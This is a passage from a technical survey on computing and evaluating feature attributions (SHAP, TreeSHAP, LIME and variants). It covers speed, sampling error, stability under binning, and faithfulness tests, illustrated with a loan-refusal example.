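Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) developed *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, a faster way to calculate path-dependent SHAP values. A feature's Shapley value equals its average effect when every other feature is present with probability p, averaged again over all p from 0 to 1. For a tree, this effect is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum over a few well-chosen values of p can give the exact average. Eight values of p were enough to make the results as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allowed, even for very deep trees. The older algorithm became numerically unstable beyond a depth of 32.

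For a model of 1,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, trained on census data, the older algorithm took 7.8 seconds to explain 1,000 rows on a processor and the new one took 1.3 seconds. Across 12 models, the speedup on a processor ranged from almost none to a factor of 10.6. The code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, and the shap package calls XGBoost's code when it computes path-dependent values for XGBoost models. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a related method, was 15 to 30 times as fast as the shap package's tree algorithm on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep.

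Marginal values for trees now also take much less computation. The original algorithm compares every explained row with every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, avoids this by grouping rows by the pattern of splits they pass and fail. A path with six splits has at most 64 patterns. Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern, calculates the contributions for the patterns once and looks up the right one for each explained row.

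The test used network-intrusion data with about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows. The model had 100 trees of depth 6.

| Method | Time for all explanations |
|---|---|
| shap package | 8 years (estimated) |
| PLTreeShap, the fastest earlier method | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf on a processor | 162 seconds |
| Woodelf on a graphics card | 16 seconds |

The number of possible patterns doubles with each level of depth, so Woodelf may lose its advantage on very deep trees. It may also lose it on small data sets. Nadel and Wettenstein also warn that the shap package's tree explainer uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background data set. If an analyst has sorted the rows by date or loan size, those 100 may be a poor sample.

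### Linear models and learned explainers

A linear model takes even less computation, because its marginal Shapley values follow directly from its coefficients and the feature means. This shortcut normally requires access to the coefficients, but if a black-box model is known to be linear, M + 1 suitably chosen evaluations are enough to calculate its coefficients and constant, and the shortcut then works for every row. LIME and KernelSHAP can't use this shortcut because they don't assume that the model is linear.

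Other shortcuts work for any model but move the computation to an earlier stage. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced *FastSHAP*, which trains a neural network to output attributions directly. FastSHAP draws a training row and some coalitions, then adjusts the network to reduce the same weighted error that KernelSHAP minimizes. This avoids training on exact Shapley values, which would take far too much computation. Once trained, the network explains each instance in a single run, without solving a new regression as KernelSHAP does and without evaluating the black-box model.

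On three tabular data sets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Jethani and colleagues timed the methods only on images:

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |

Based on these figures, the break-even point is about 1,500 explanations for CIFAR-10 and 130 for Imagenette. A lender that explains every refusal for a year would probably save more computation than the training used, but an auditor with 50 files would not.

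FastSHAP is model-agnostic because it uses only the model's outputs, but its users can't control the error in a particular explanation. A KernelSHAP user who doubts Alice's attribution can sample more coalitions, whereas rerunning FastSHAP gives the same answer. Checking that the attributions add up to the prediction doesn't help either, because for tabular data FastSHAP makes them add up by spreading any discrepancy evenly over the features. If the lender retrains the credit model, it also has to retrain the explainer.

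By default, FastSHAP also replaces the average over background rows with another trained network, which predicts the black-box model's output from the features that are present. Each coalition then needs one run instead of 40, but the result approximates conditional values rather than marginal ones. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a simplified model to the original and calculates values that are exact only for the simplified model. This was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as sampling at similar accuracy.

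### Why timing comparisons disagree

Published timings can conflict. In an experiment published in *Beyond Demographic Parity* and reprinted in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) timed LIME and TreeSHAP on XGBoost models with random data. They varied the number of rows while keeping five features, and separately varied the number of features while keeping 1,000 rows. LIME took considerably longer, and the gap widened as the data grew.

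The business-research study *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that LIME was about 300 times as fast as SHAP. On a server with 80 processor cores, LIME took an average of 0.1 seconds per explanation, while SHAP took 30 seconds, or 90 seconds in a further set of models. SHAP accounted for 27.6 of the project's 35.6 days of computation.

The choice of SHAP algorithm probably explains most of the contradiction. The SHAP times in the business-research study are typical of a model-agnostic algorithm. However, a factor of 300 is far larger than Patel's 12 and would require more model evaluations or slower software.

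### Ways to reduce the cost

Using fewer background rows is the most direct way to reduce KernelSHAP's computation. Cutting Patel's 40 rows to 10 would reduce the number of evaluations from 60,000 to 15,000, but it would double the typical error in the background averages. A single baseline row would need only 1,500 evaluations, fewer than LIME. However, it would change what the attributions measure as well as their precision, because they would explain the difference from that row's prediction rather than from the average prediction over the background data.

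Using fewer coalitions, or fewer perturbed samples in LIME, leaves the question unchanged. The price is more random variation between runs.

Grouping one-hot columns, as Patel did, lets a fixed budget of 1,500 coalitions cover a much larger share of the possible coalitions, though it saves no evaluations. The 1,500 are more than a third of the 4,096 coalitions of Patel's 12 features, but a negligible share of the roughly 8 × 10³¹ coalitions of the model's 106 encoded columns.

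Grouping can also change the attributions of features outside the group. Suppose Alice's refusal probability rises by 0.30 only if her loan amount, duration and purpose are all present. If the three features are treated separately, each gets 0.10. If amount and duration are grouped, the group and the purpose get 0.15 each, so the purpose's attribution rises by 0.05 although the model is unchanged.

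The perturbed samples are independent, so 30 machines could cut the slow model's ten-minute KernelSHAP explanation to about 20 seconds. Running them in parallel doesn't change the attributions if the software handles random seeds properly. Patel set the seed separately for each instance and repeat, so the results didn't depend on how the work was divided. The total number of evaluations stays the same, so a lender that pays another company for each prediction saves no money.

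A user who can't see inside a model can still use TreeSHAP by training a tree ensemble to imitate the model and explaining the imitation. Wettenstein and colleagues mention several studies that do this. The user evaluates the original model only to train the imitation, and each explanation after that takes very little computation. But the attributions are exact only for the imitation, and where it differs from the original, they may include reasons that played no part in Alice's refusal.

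## How repeatable the attributions are

LIME and KernelSHAP return slightly different attributions for Alice on each run because they sample at random. LIME draws new values for every column, while KernelSHAP draws new coalitions, and also new background rows if the user hasn't fixed them. The model and Alice's row stay the same, so the differences are sampling error.

Sampling error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of perturbed samples or coalitions. Halving it therefore takes four times as many model evaluations, and gaining one more reliable decimal place takes a hundred times as many. KernelSHAP can eliminate sampling error by evaluating every coalition against a fixed background, which is feasible for a table with 12 features because there are only 4,096 coalitions. LIME can't eliminate it for tables with continuous columns, because there are always new values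 to draw.

Whether the error matters depends on how close the features' attributions are. If the true gap between two of Alice's features equals one standard deviation of the noise in the estimated gap, about one run in six ranks them in the wrong order. Two runs then give different orders more than a quarter of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, a run almost never reverses the order.

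### Where KernelSHAP's error comes from

Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census-income model and compared the results with the true Shapley values. They split the error into bias, the distance between the average of the runs and the true values, and variance, the spread of the runs around their average. Almost all of the error was variance, which users can reduce by sampling more coalitions. A large bias might have remained after any number of reruns.

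No one had proved that KernelSHAP is unbiased, so Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version. The regression depends on how often each pair of features appears together in the coalitions. KernelSHAP counts this in its sample, while the unbiased version calculates the exact frequencies from the sampling rule. Using the exact frequencies made the estimates far noisier.

A purely additive model helps explain why. An additive surrogate fits its coalition values perfectly, so ordinary regression recovers the exact attributions from any sufficiently varied sample. If we replace the sample's own frequencies with theoretical ones in one part of the calculation, that part no longer matches the part still based on the sample, and the attributions become noisy. In the original KernelSHAP, sampling error comes only from interactions that the additive surrogate cannot reproduce.

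Pairing each coalition with its complement removes much of the remaining error. If the explainer evaluates a coalition with Alice's loan amount and savings, it also evaluates the one with only her other values. Suppose two features interact, and SHAP gives each of them half of the interaction. The surrogate is then correct when both are present or both are absent, and wrong by half the interaction when only one is present. A coalition and its complement therefore have the same error. Each feature is present in exactly one of the two, so shifting credit from one feature to another can't improve the fit on one coalition without worsening it on the other. With enough pairs to solve the regression, KernelSHAP computes the exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions among three or more features.

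Real models do have such interactions, so pairing reduces the error without removing it. Covert and Lee counted how many coalitions each version needed to reach the same accuracy, using 100 instances from each of four data sets. The table gives the counts as multiples of the lowest:

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
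| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original version about nine times as fast on average, but only 2.5 times as fast on the gene data. Covert and Lee proved that pairing never increases the variance of any single attribution in the unbiased version, even after counting the extra evaluations, but the evidence for the original version is experimental.

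### Knowing when to stop

A fixed number of coalitions may be too few for one applicant and more than necessary for another. Covert and Lee propose sampling until the largest standard deviation of any attribution estimate falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If Alice's attributions range from −0.10 to 0.20, the gap is 0.30, and the explainer stops once every standard deviation is below 0.003.

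The same rule also forecasts how many coalitions a run will need. If the largest standard deviation is 0.012 after 500 coalitions, which is four times the target, the run will need about 16 times as many coalitions, or 8,000. In tests, the forecasts started too high and became more accurate as the runs progressed.

The forecast relies on variance falling as 1/n. Covert and Lee proved this rate for the unbiased version but only observed it for the original, where variance multiplied by n stayed constant in their runs. To estimate the original version's variance, they compute separate attributions from small batches of coalitions, measure the scatter and scale it down to the full sample. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not get this method to work reliably, and it sometimes gave wildly wrong variances. They recommend either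 resampling the coalitions already evaluated or using the standard error formula for least squares, which gave closely matching results.

The stopping rule is better at stabilizing the size of the attributions than their order. Two features whose attributions differ by 0.001 can still swap ranks after the run has met the 0.003 target. A lender who must name the four main reasons for a refusal needs to check specifically that the gap between the fourth and fifth features is clearly larger than the noise.

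### Choosing better coalitions

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights in the regression. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this choice, though natural, is only a rule of thumb. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, draws coalitions in proportion to their leverage, a standard measure of how much a fitted regression depends on a particular row. Calculating leverage for all 2^M coalitions would normally remove the savings from sampling, but they proved that here a coalition's leverage is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size.

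Leverage SHAP picks a coalition size between 1 and M − 1, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. It also adjusts the regression weights so that the changed sampling frequencies don't change the target. With Alice's 16 features, 32 percent of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions that contain only one feature or leave only one out, and 4 percent are coalitions of eight. For Leverage SHAP, the corresponding figures are 13 and 7 percent.

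Musco and Witter proved that if the number of sampled coalitions is roughly proportional to M log M + M/ε, the regression's total squared error over all coalitions is, with high probability, within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. This also limits the error in the attributions, but the limit is looser when an additive surrogate fits the value function badly. Strong interactions therefore weaken the guarantee, and in the experiments they also increased the error of every regression-based method.

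The tests used tree ensembles because TreeSHAP can compute their exact attributions. The next table shows the average squared error relative to the squared size of the true attributions, with ten coalitions per feature. "Plain" sampling draws coalitions independently, while the shap package already pairs coalitions and avoids repeats.

| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | shap package | Leverage SHAP |
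|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On the census data, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 24, 10 and 6 percent of the attributions' overall size. Over eight data sets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the squared error of the shap package, a useful gain but smaller than the package's own improvement over plain KernelSHAP. The proof doesn't cover the released code, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for this version too, but have not proved it.

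KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Leverage SHAP appeared. *A unified framework for provably efficient algorithms to estimate Shapley values* (2025), which covers both methods, has since provided one. The main reason to prefer Leverage SHAP is now its lower measured error.

Goldwasser and Hooker reduce the sampling error without changing which coalitions the explainer tries. They approximate the black-box model near the instance with a simple formula whose exact Shapley values they can easily calculate, then run the same coalitions through both. If the sample overstates the loan duration's share by 0.01 in the formula, it probably overstates that share in the black-box model too, so they subtract a suitable multiple of the known error from the black-box estimate. This correction does not bias the estimate, even if the formula is a poor approximation.

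A poor approximation makes the correction less useful. With KernelSHAP and marginal replacement on German credit data, the correction reduced the variance by 94 percent for a logistic regression, 80 percent for a neural network and 14 percent for a random forest. A random forest's output changes in steps, so a smooth formula approximates it poorly. On census data the reduction was at most 7 percent for all three models. The user also needs the model's derivatives, or extra model evaluations to approximate them.

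### Why LIME's list of features changes

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, the distance between the coefficients in their simplified version of tabular LIME and their limiting values also shrinks at least as fast as the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. But many users see only a short list of features, and a small change in the coefficients can change which features are listed.

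*s-LIME* shows that LIME's attributions can change between runs, using breast-cancer data and a random forest of 500 trees. LIME explained one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 perturbed samples per run and a lasso to select five features. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order varied.

The lasso adds features one at a time, each time selecting the one most correlated with the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. If two features are nearly tied, which one enters depends on the random draws. That choice changes what remains to be explained, so it can affect later choices. Requesting all the features avoids this problem, although near-tied features can still swap ranks.

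Narrow kernels are another source of variance, because they give most perturbed samples almost no weight. We can express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. The next table applies the standard formula to 5,000 perturbed samples in LIME's tabular procedure, with 16 continuous columns in four bins each:

| Kernel width | Effective sample size |
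|---|---|
| 3 (documented default) | about 4,950 |
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 0.75 | about 240 |
| 0.5 | less than 1 |

Weighting at LIME's default kernel width loses almost none of the sampled data, so it doesn't explain why default LIME's attributions vary on tabular data. But reducing the width to make the explanation more local soon leaves hardly any data with enough weight to affect the fit. At a width of 0.5, a single sample can outweigh all the others.

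Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability on images to the same cause. They consider an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25. A typical perturbed sample removes half the patches and has a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample that removes a single patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only two samples in 100,000 remove fewer than two patches. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit, and what is left of the coefficients depends on the few samples that happen to remove very few patches. In one example with 16,384 samples, two random seeds produced clearly different explanations.

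These weights assume a distance based on the number of missing patches. With the cosine distance that LIME uses for text, a sample missing half its components would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same width, so a width is hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a number of samples sufficient for image LIME to reach a given precision, and this number also grows quickly as the kernel narrows. It contains the factor exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width, so halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. The number actually needed is probably far smaller.

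### What the remedies for LIME cost

A common measure of stability is the Jaccard similarity between the feature lists from two runs, which is the number of features the lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five features that share four score 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order of the features and the size of their attributions, so two runs could rank the same features in opposite orders and still score 1. It also requires repeated runs, and ten runs take ten times the computation of one, though averaging their attributions reduces the noise by a factor of about three.

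*s-LIME* keeps sampling until the choice of features is stable. Before the lasso adds each feature, a statistical test checks whether the leading candidate would probably still lead the runner-up in a fresh sample. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm estimates how many samples would be enough, draws more and restarts the selection. At a 5 percent significance level, the lead must be at least about 1.64 standard errors. If it is only 0.5 standard errors after 1,000 samples, the algorithm estimates that about 10,800 are needed.

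This adds computation but doesn't reduce faithfulness, because LIME's target is unchanged. However, the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the gap between two competing features, and an exact tie would need infinitely many. The algorithm therefore has an upper limit, beyond which it selects features without testing them. Near-ties cause much of the instability, and the closest ones are those that go untested. For a truly tied pair, reporting the tie would be more informative than drawing more samples to rank the two features.

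*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, by Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, describes several LIME variants, including DLIME, which removes the randomness by grouping the training rows into clusters and fitting the surrogate to the cluster nearest to the instance. Reruns agree far more often, but a small cluster can make the surrogate less accurate. The user also needs the training data, and two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cluster boundary may get explanations fitted to different rows.

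Fixing the random seed is a simpler way to make ordinary LIME deterministic. The lender then sees the same numbers on every run, but they contain as much sampling error as before, and repeated runs no longer reveal it. DLIME has a similar weakness, because the cluster it uses as a neighbourhood can be unrepresentative in the same way every time.

BayLIME adds prior knowledge to LIME's surrogate model through Bayesian linear regression, so each coefficient combines the user's prior belief with evidence from the perturbed samples. The prior stays the same between runs, so giving it more weight makes the coefficients vary less. But if the prior is wrong, the explanation will be consistently wrong. It may even describe the user's expectations better than it describes the model, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding unexpected model behaviour.

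The Bayesian approach can also give each coefficient an interval instead of a single number, which helps if the intervals show that two features are indistinguishable. But an interval for sampling error narrows with more samples even when the linear surrogate fits the model badly. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the surrogate's prediction for the instance generally stays wrong however many samples LIME draws, even when the black-box model is linear. In 100 repeated runs, the errors clustered around a value clearly different from zero.

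Tan and colleagues change the sampling instead, to avoid drawing distant samples when the kernel would give them almost no weight. Their binomial version of GLIME uses LIME's weights as sampling probabilities and then counts every sample equally. It approaches the same coefficients as LIME as the number of samples grows, but needs far fewer samples to get close to them.

The user still has to choose the kernel width, σ. This version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). At a width of 1, it keeps 73 percent of the patches. At 0.25, it removes fewer than two in ten million, so for a 20-patch image, a run of 16,384 samples would most likely consist entirely of unchanged copies. The coefficients would then be perfectly repeatable, but all zero. Better sampling can't fix this, because LIME's own target contains almost no information at that width.

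Tan and colleagues also propose versions that draw samples from a distribution centred on the instance, such as a Gaussian, without using a reference image. These fit the model's nearby behaviour better and don't depend on whether missing patches are filled with grey or black. But their coefficients no longer estimate the effect of removing a patch. They are closer to slopes, so the added stability comes partly from measuring a different quantity.

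A more flexible surrogate is another option. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced the ridge regression with decision trees and random forests to explain network-intrusion detectors. With some sampling distributions, the tree-based surrogates fitted the detectors almost perfectly, and their lists of features were also more consistent. However, a tree doesn't provide one signed coefficient per feature. Its usual importance scores can show that loan duration was influential but not whether it counted for or against Alice, so the lender would also have to read the tree's rules.

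### An age column in bins

Patel's census experiment shows why anyone comparing explanations needs to know their rerun error. Patel tested how LIME and KernelSHAP explanations change when one feature is rounded before it reaches the model. The records came from the UCI Adult data set, and the model was a random forest of 200 trees that was not changed after training. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin, using three, five or ten bins that either were equally wide or held about the same number of people. With three equally wide bins, everyone younger than about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

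The same 120 people served in all six conditions. As a baseline, Patel left the ages alone and changed only the random seed, with three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME. The table gives the median change in the age attribution, and then that change as a multiple of the baseline:

| Age bins | KernelSHAP change | Multiple | LIME change | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
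| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal counts | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal counts | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal counts | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| New seed only | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0023 | 1 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its baseline in all six conditions, and LIME's did in only two. The raw changes can't be compared directly because KernelSHAP's are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes per standard deviation. When Patel converted both to shares of the total attribution, KernelSHAP responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME, and LIME's change exceeded its baseline in only one condition.

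Binning may still have affected LIME when the multiple is below 1. Patel used the same seeds before and after binning, so most of the random error cancelled and very small effects became measurable. But a user who compared one ordinary LIME run before binning with one after it could not have told such an effect from noise.

Binning hardly changed the rankings. The median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was complete in every condition. Patel compared whole rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.993. The typical correlation between reruns with different seeds was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and a value as low as LIME's requires several swaps or larger moves. Between the rankings before and after binning, it never fell below 0.979 for KernelSHAP or 0.986 for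 LIME, so changing the seed disturbed LIME's ranking more than binning did.

Checking the model's predictions would not have revealed the changes in the attributions. Binning altered the predicted class for at most 5.8 percent of the people and barely affected accuracy on test data. Yet in every condition, at least 45 percent of the people kept the same predicted class while their KernelSHAP attribution for age changed by an amount larger than 95 percent of the changes from reseeding. With three equally spaced bins, the share was 94 percent.

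### Is the larger response a fault?

It would be easy to conclude that KernelSHAP is oversensitive to a harmless step in data preparation. Patel does not settle whether the larger response is a virtue or a defect, but shows that binning changes the input that KernelSHAP explains. It makes no difference whether one rounds the ages before or after KernelSHAP combines the person's row with a background row, because each age comes whole from one of them. If q is the rounding rule, x the person and B the background data, then

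KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The left side of the equation is the explanation of the model with the rounding step, for the original person. The right side is the explanation of the original model for the same person with a rounded age, compared with a background whose ages are also rounded. Patel checked the equation on 12 people in two conditions and found no difference between the sides. With the rounding step, KernelSHAP therefore gives a 40-year-old exactly the attributions it would give an otherwise identical 29-year-old under the original model and the rounded background. These may well differ from the original attributions if age affects the model's output. A user who wants an explanation of the rounded row may welcome the change, while one interested in the person's real age may regard it as instability.

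LIME has no such equivalence. It draws ages from the original distribution and fits a slope to the original ages, while the model responds in steps. With LIME's own binning switched off, as in this experiment, the draws also centre on the average age in the training data. A line fitted across the whole range mostly captures the overall trend, which rounding changes fairly little. LIME's small response may therefore reflect that its age coefficient already depended little on the individual's age.

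Local accuracy gives another reason for the difference. Suppose rounding a person's age raises the prediction from 0.40 to 0.43 and the base value stays at 0.24. SHAP's attributions must then rise by 0.03 in total, most likely through age. LIME's constant can rise by 0.03 while every coefficient stays the same. The data fit this explanation. Across people, the change in the age attribution correlated with the change in the prediction at between 0.42 and 0.76 for KernelSHAP, but typically at about 0.10 for LIME. Part of SHAP's stronger response may therefore follow from its definition. Patel could not separate this from the effect of LIME's sampling, or from the possibility that noise hid a real response.

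KernelSHAP also used 12 times as many model evaluations as LIME, and its rerun error, on the scale of shares, was about a fifth of LIME's. If LIME's error falls as 1/√n, giving LIME the same 60,000 evaluations would divide its error by about 3.5, leaving it only about 1.5 times as noisy as KernelSHAP. Most of the measured gap in repeatability may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

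With the smaller baseline, LIME's multiples in the table would rise by the same factor, and four of the six conditions would exceed 1 instead of two. KernelSHAP's multiples depend even more on the settings, because trying all 4,096 coalitions would reduce its baseline to zero. These are estimates rather than results, but they are a reason not to treat "six out of six against two out of six" as a fixed property of the two methods.

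KernelSHAP's baseline probably also understates its full uncertainty, because Patel describes only a single background of 40 rows. Reruns that share this background don't measure the error from the choice of rows. A lender who wants to know how far to trust Alice's numbers should redraw the background as well as the coalitions.

Attributions can be misleading even when they have no sampling error. With five bins, LIME's coefficients for a linear model were close to zero on every rerun, although the model used every feature. In the binning experiment, a complete run of KernelSHAP would have produced the same attributions for the 40-year-old every time, but they would have been correct for someone aged 29. If Alice's lender computed her Shapley values exactly against a background of applicants with the same loan duration as hers, the value for duration would be zero on every rerun, even if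 the model refused her because her loan was long.

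## How faithfulness is defined and tested

Measuring how faithful an attribution is requires choosing which aspect of the model's behaviour to compare it with. Sarpong and Commey point out that the definitions in use are not equivalent.

Most tests remove features and compare the change in the model's output with the attributions. In the table below, R is the set of removed features, Δ(R) is the drop in output when their values are replaced, and φ(R) is the sum of their attributions. In the first row, m is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

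| Test | Formula | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted R² | 1 − Σ π(z)[f(h(z)) − g(z)]² / Σ π(z)[f(h(z)) − m]² | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between φ(R) and Δ(R) over random sets R | 1 |
| Selectivity, or deletion | Average output while removing features one by one, highest attribution first | As low as possible |
| Infidelity | Average of [φ(R) − Δ(R)]² over random sets R | 0 |
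| Recall of known features | Share of the features the model really uses that the explanation lists | 1 |

Weighted R² measures how closely the surrogate matches the model on the perturbed samples. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking this fit for LIME, whose attributions describe the surrogate and may not hold for the original model. A good fit on LIME's samples doesn't guarantee a good fit on real rows, since many of those samples combine feature values that never occur together.

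Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the attributions of removed features track the resulting drops in the model's output. Doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged. The user chooses how many features to remove and what to replace them with. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, used 100 random sets of six features and two kinds of replacement value. A variant called the faithfulness estimate removes one feature at a time.

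Selectivity uses only how the attributions rank the features, while infidelity also checks the attributions' size and sign. The general form of infidelity can handle partial changes to a feature, and multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature. This treats attributions as slopes, so SHAP values must first be converted to slopes.

Measuring recall requires a model whose important features are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that could use at most ten words for any one text, then measured what fraction of those words LIME listed. Because recall only measures which features are listed, an explanation can have perfect recall even if it gives every feature the wrong sign.

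### The sickness score under six tests

In the sickness score example, the choice of test can decide which method looks more faithful. Removing one of the patient's two symptoms raises the score from 2 to 5, and removing both lowers it to 0. SHAP gives each symptom +1, and LIME with a narrow kernel (q = 0.1) gives each about −2.3. LIME is therefore closer when the test removes one symptom (a drop of 2 − 5 = −3), while SHAP's attributions add up to exactly the drop of 2 when the test removes both.

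| Test | SHAP | LIME | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted R² with LIME's kernel | −1.05 | 0.66 | LIME |
| Infidelity, removing one symptom | 16 | 0.5 | LIME |
| Infidelity, all three removals equally often | 10.7 | 14.6 | SHAP |
| Correlation over all three removals | 1 | −1 | SHAP |
| Selectivity | Same | Same | Neither |
| Gap between the attributions' sum and the total of 2 | 0 | 6.5 | SHAP |

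SHAP gets a perfect correlation even though its attributions have the wrong sign for both single removals. Its attributions sum to 1, 1 and 2 for the three removals, and the drops are −3, −3 and 2, so the larger sum goes with the larger drop. Selectivity can't separate the methods because each method gives the two symptoms equal attributions.

The two infidelity rows differ only in how often the test removes both symptoms. SHAP has the lower infidelity if that happens in more than about 27 percent of trials. The attribution that minimizes infidelity also depends on this share, ranging from −3 per symptom when the test removes only one at a time to +1 when it always removes both. Minimizing infidelity is a weighted regression in which the choice of removals acts as the kernel, so an explainer whose own kernel resembles that choice has an advantage unrelated to the model.

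### Scores that follow from the method's definition

Feature ablation explains a prediction by replacing one feature at a time, usually with its average, and reporting the drop in output as that feature's attribution. The faithfulness estimate also replaces one feature at a time, then correlates the drops with the attributions. If both use the same replacement values, feature ablation's attributions are identical to the drops, so the correlation is 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports that feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1, and attributes this to the shared logic.

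Feature ablation can get a perfect infidelity score and still be a poor explainer. Suppose a model refuses any loan that is too large or too long, and Alice's is both. If only one of those values is replaced with an acceptable one, the model still refuses her, so feature ablation gives both features zero. Its infidelity on single removals is 0, the best possible score, but it gives Alice no reason for the refusal. SHAP with an acceptable loan as the baseline would give each feature half the credit.

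Checking that SHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value is uninformative as a test of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey note that methods built to sum exactly pass it trivially. A rule that assigned the whole difference to the alphabetically first column would also pass. KernelSHAP imposes the sum as a constraint on its regression, so its attributions add up exactly even when it samples far too few coalitions. LIME has a similar advantage on weighted R², because its regression minimizes the weighted squared error in the formula's numerator, apart from the effect of the penalty and the cap on features.

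### Whether the tests agree

Faithfulness tests also conflict outside invented examples. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares infidelity with two tests that judge a group of selected features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the group, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A faithful group should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The three measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

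In the tabular benchmark that included feature ablation, feature ablation did far better than LIME and KernelSHAP on the faithfulness estimate, but all three performed almost the same on selectivity. How much the methods appear to differ therefore depends on which measure is used.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the replacement value also strongly affects how attribution methods rank on deletion tests and on insertion tests, which add features instead of removing them. *ICE* (2026) found large effects for text explanations based on attention, the weights a language model gives to words while processing them. For a Llama 3.2 model on one data set, the explanations won 86 percent of comparisons when the test deleted words, but only 43 percent when it replaced them with retrieved text. Chance is about 50 percent, so the explanations appeared clearly faithful in the first version and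 worse than random in the second. For a Qwen model on the same data, both versions gave about 77 percent. Agreement across replacement rules, as with Qwen, is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score under one rule.

*ICE* also found no significant correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human explanations in any of three models. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep plausibility out of tests of faithfulness.

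A comparison with random attributions shows whether a test detects anything. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), random attributions had a rank correlation of about zero with the model's behaviour, while SHAP and LIME scored between 0.29 and 0.71 on two data sets. Both methods therefore carried some information by that measure, but the comparison can't show whether it is the right measure of faithfulness.

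Attributions can also be compared with the effects of real interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way by altering 116 features of a language model's internal activity and recording the effects. The correlation between SHAP's importance scores and the size of the effects was 0.26 when the classifier being explained was linear and 0.28 when it was a small neural network. The signs of the SHAP values had no significant correlation with the direction of the effects, whereas the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. One likely reason is that a SHAP value in a linear model is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so its sign depends on whether the feature is above or below average as well as on the sign of the weight.

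### Average and maximum sensitivity

Tests of robustness compare the attributions for an instance x with those for slightly altered versions x′:

average sensitivity = average of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector of changes. The tabular benchmark drew 20 altered versions of each instance. Maximum sensitivity can reveal a rare jump that hardly affects the average, such as LIME's jump at the edge of a bin.

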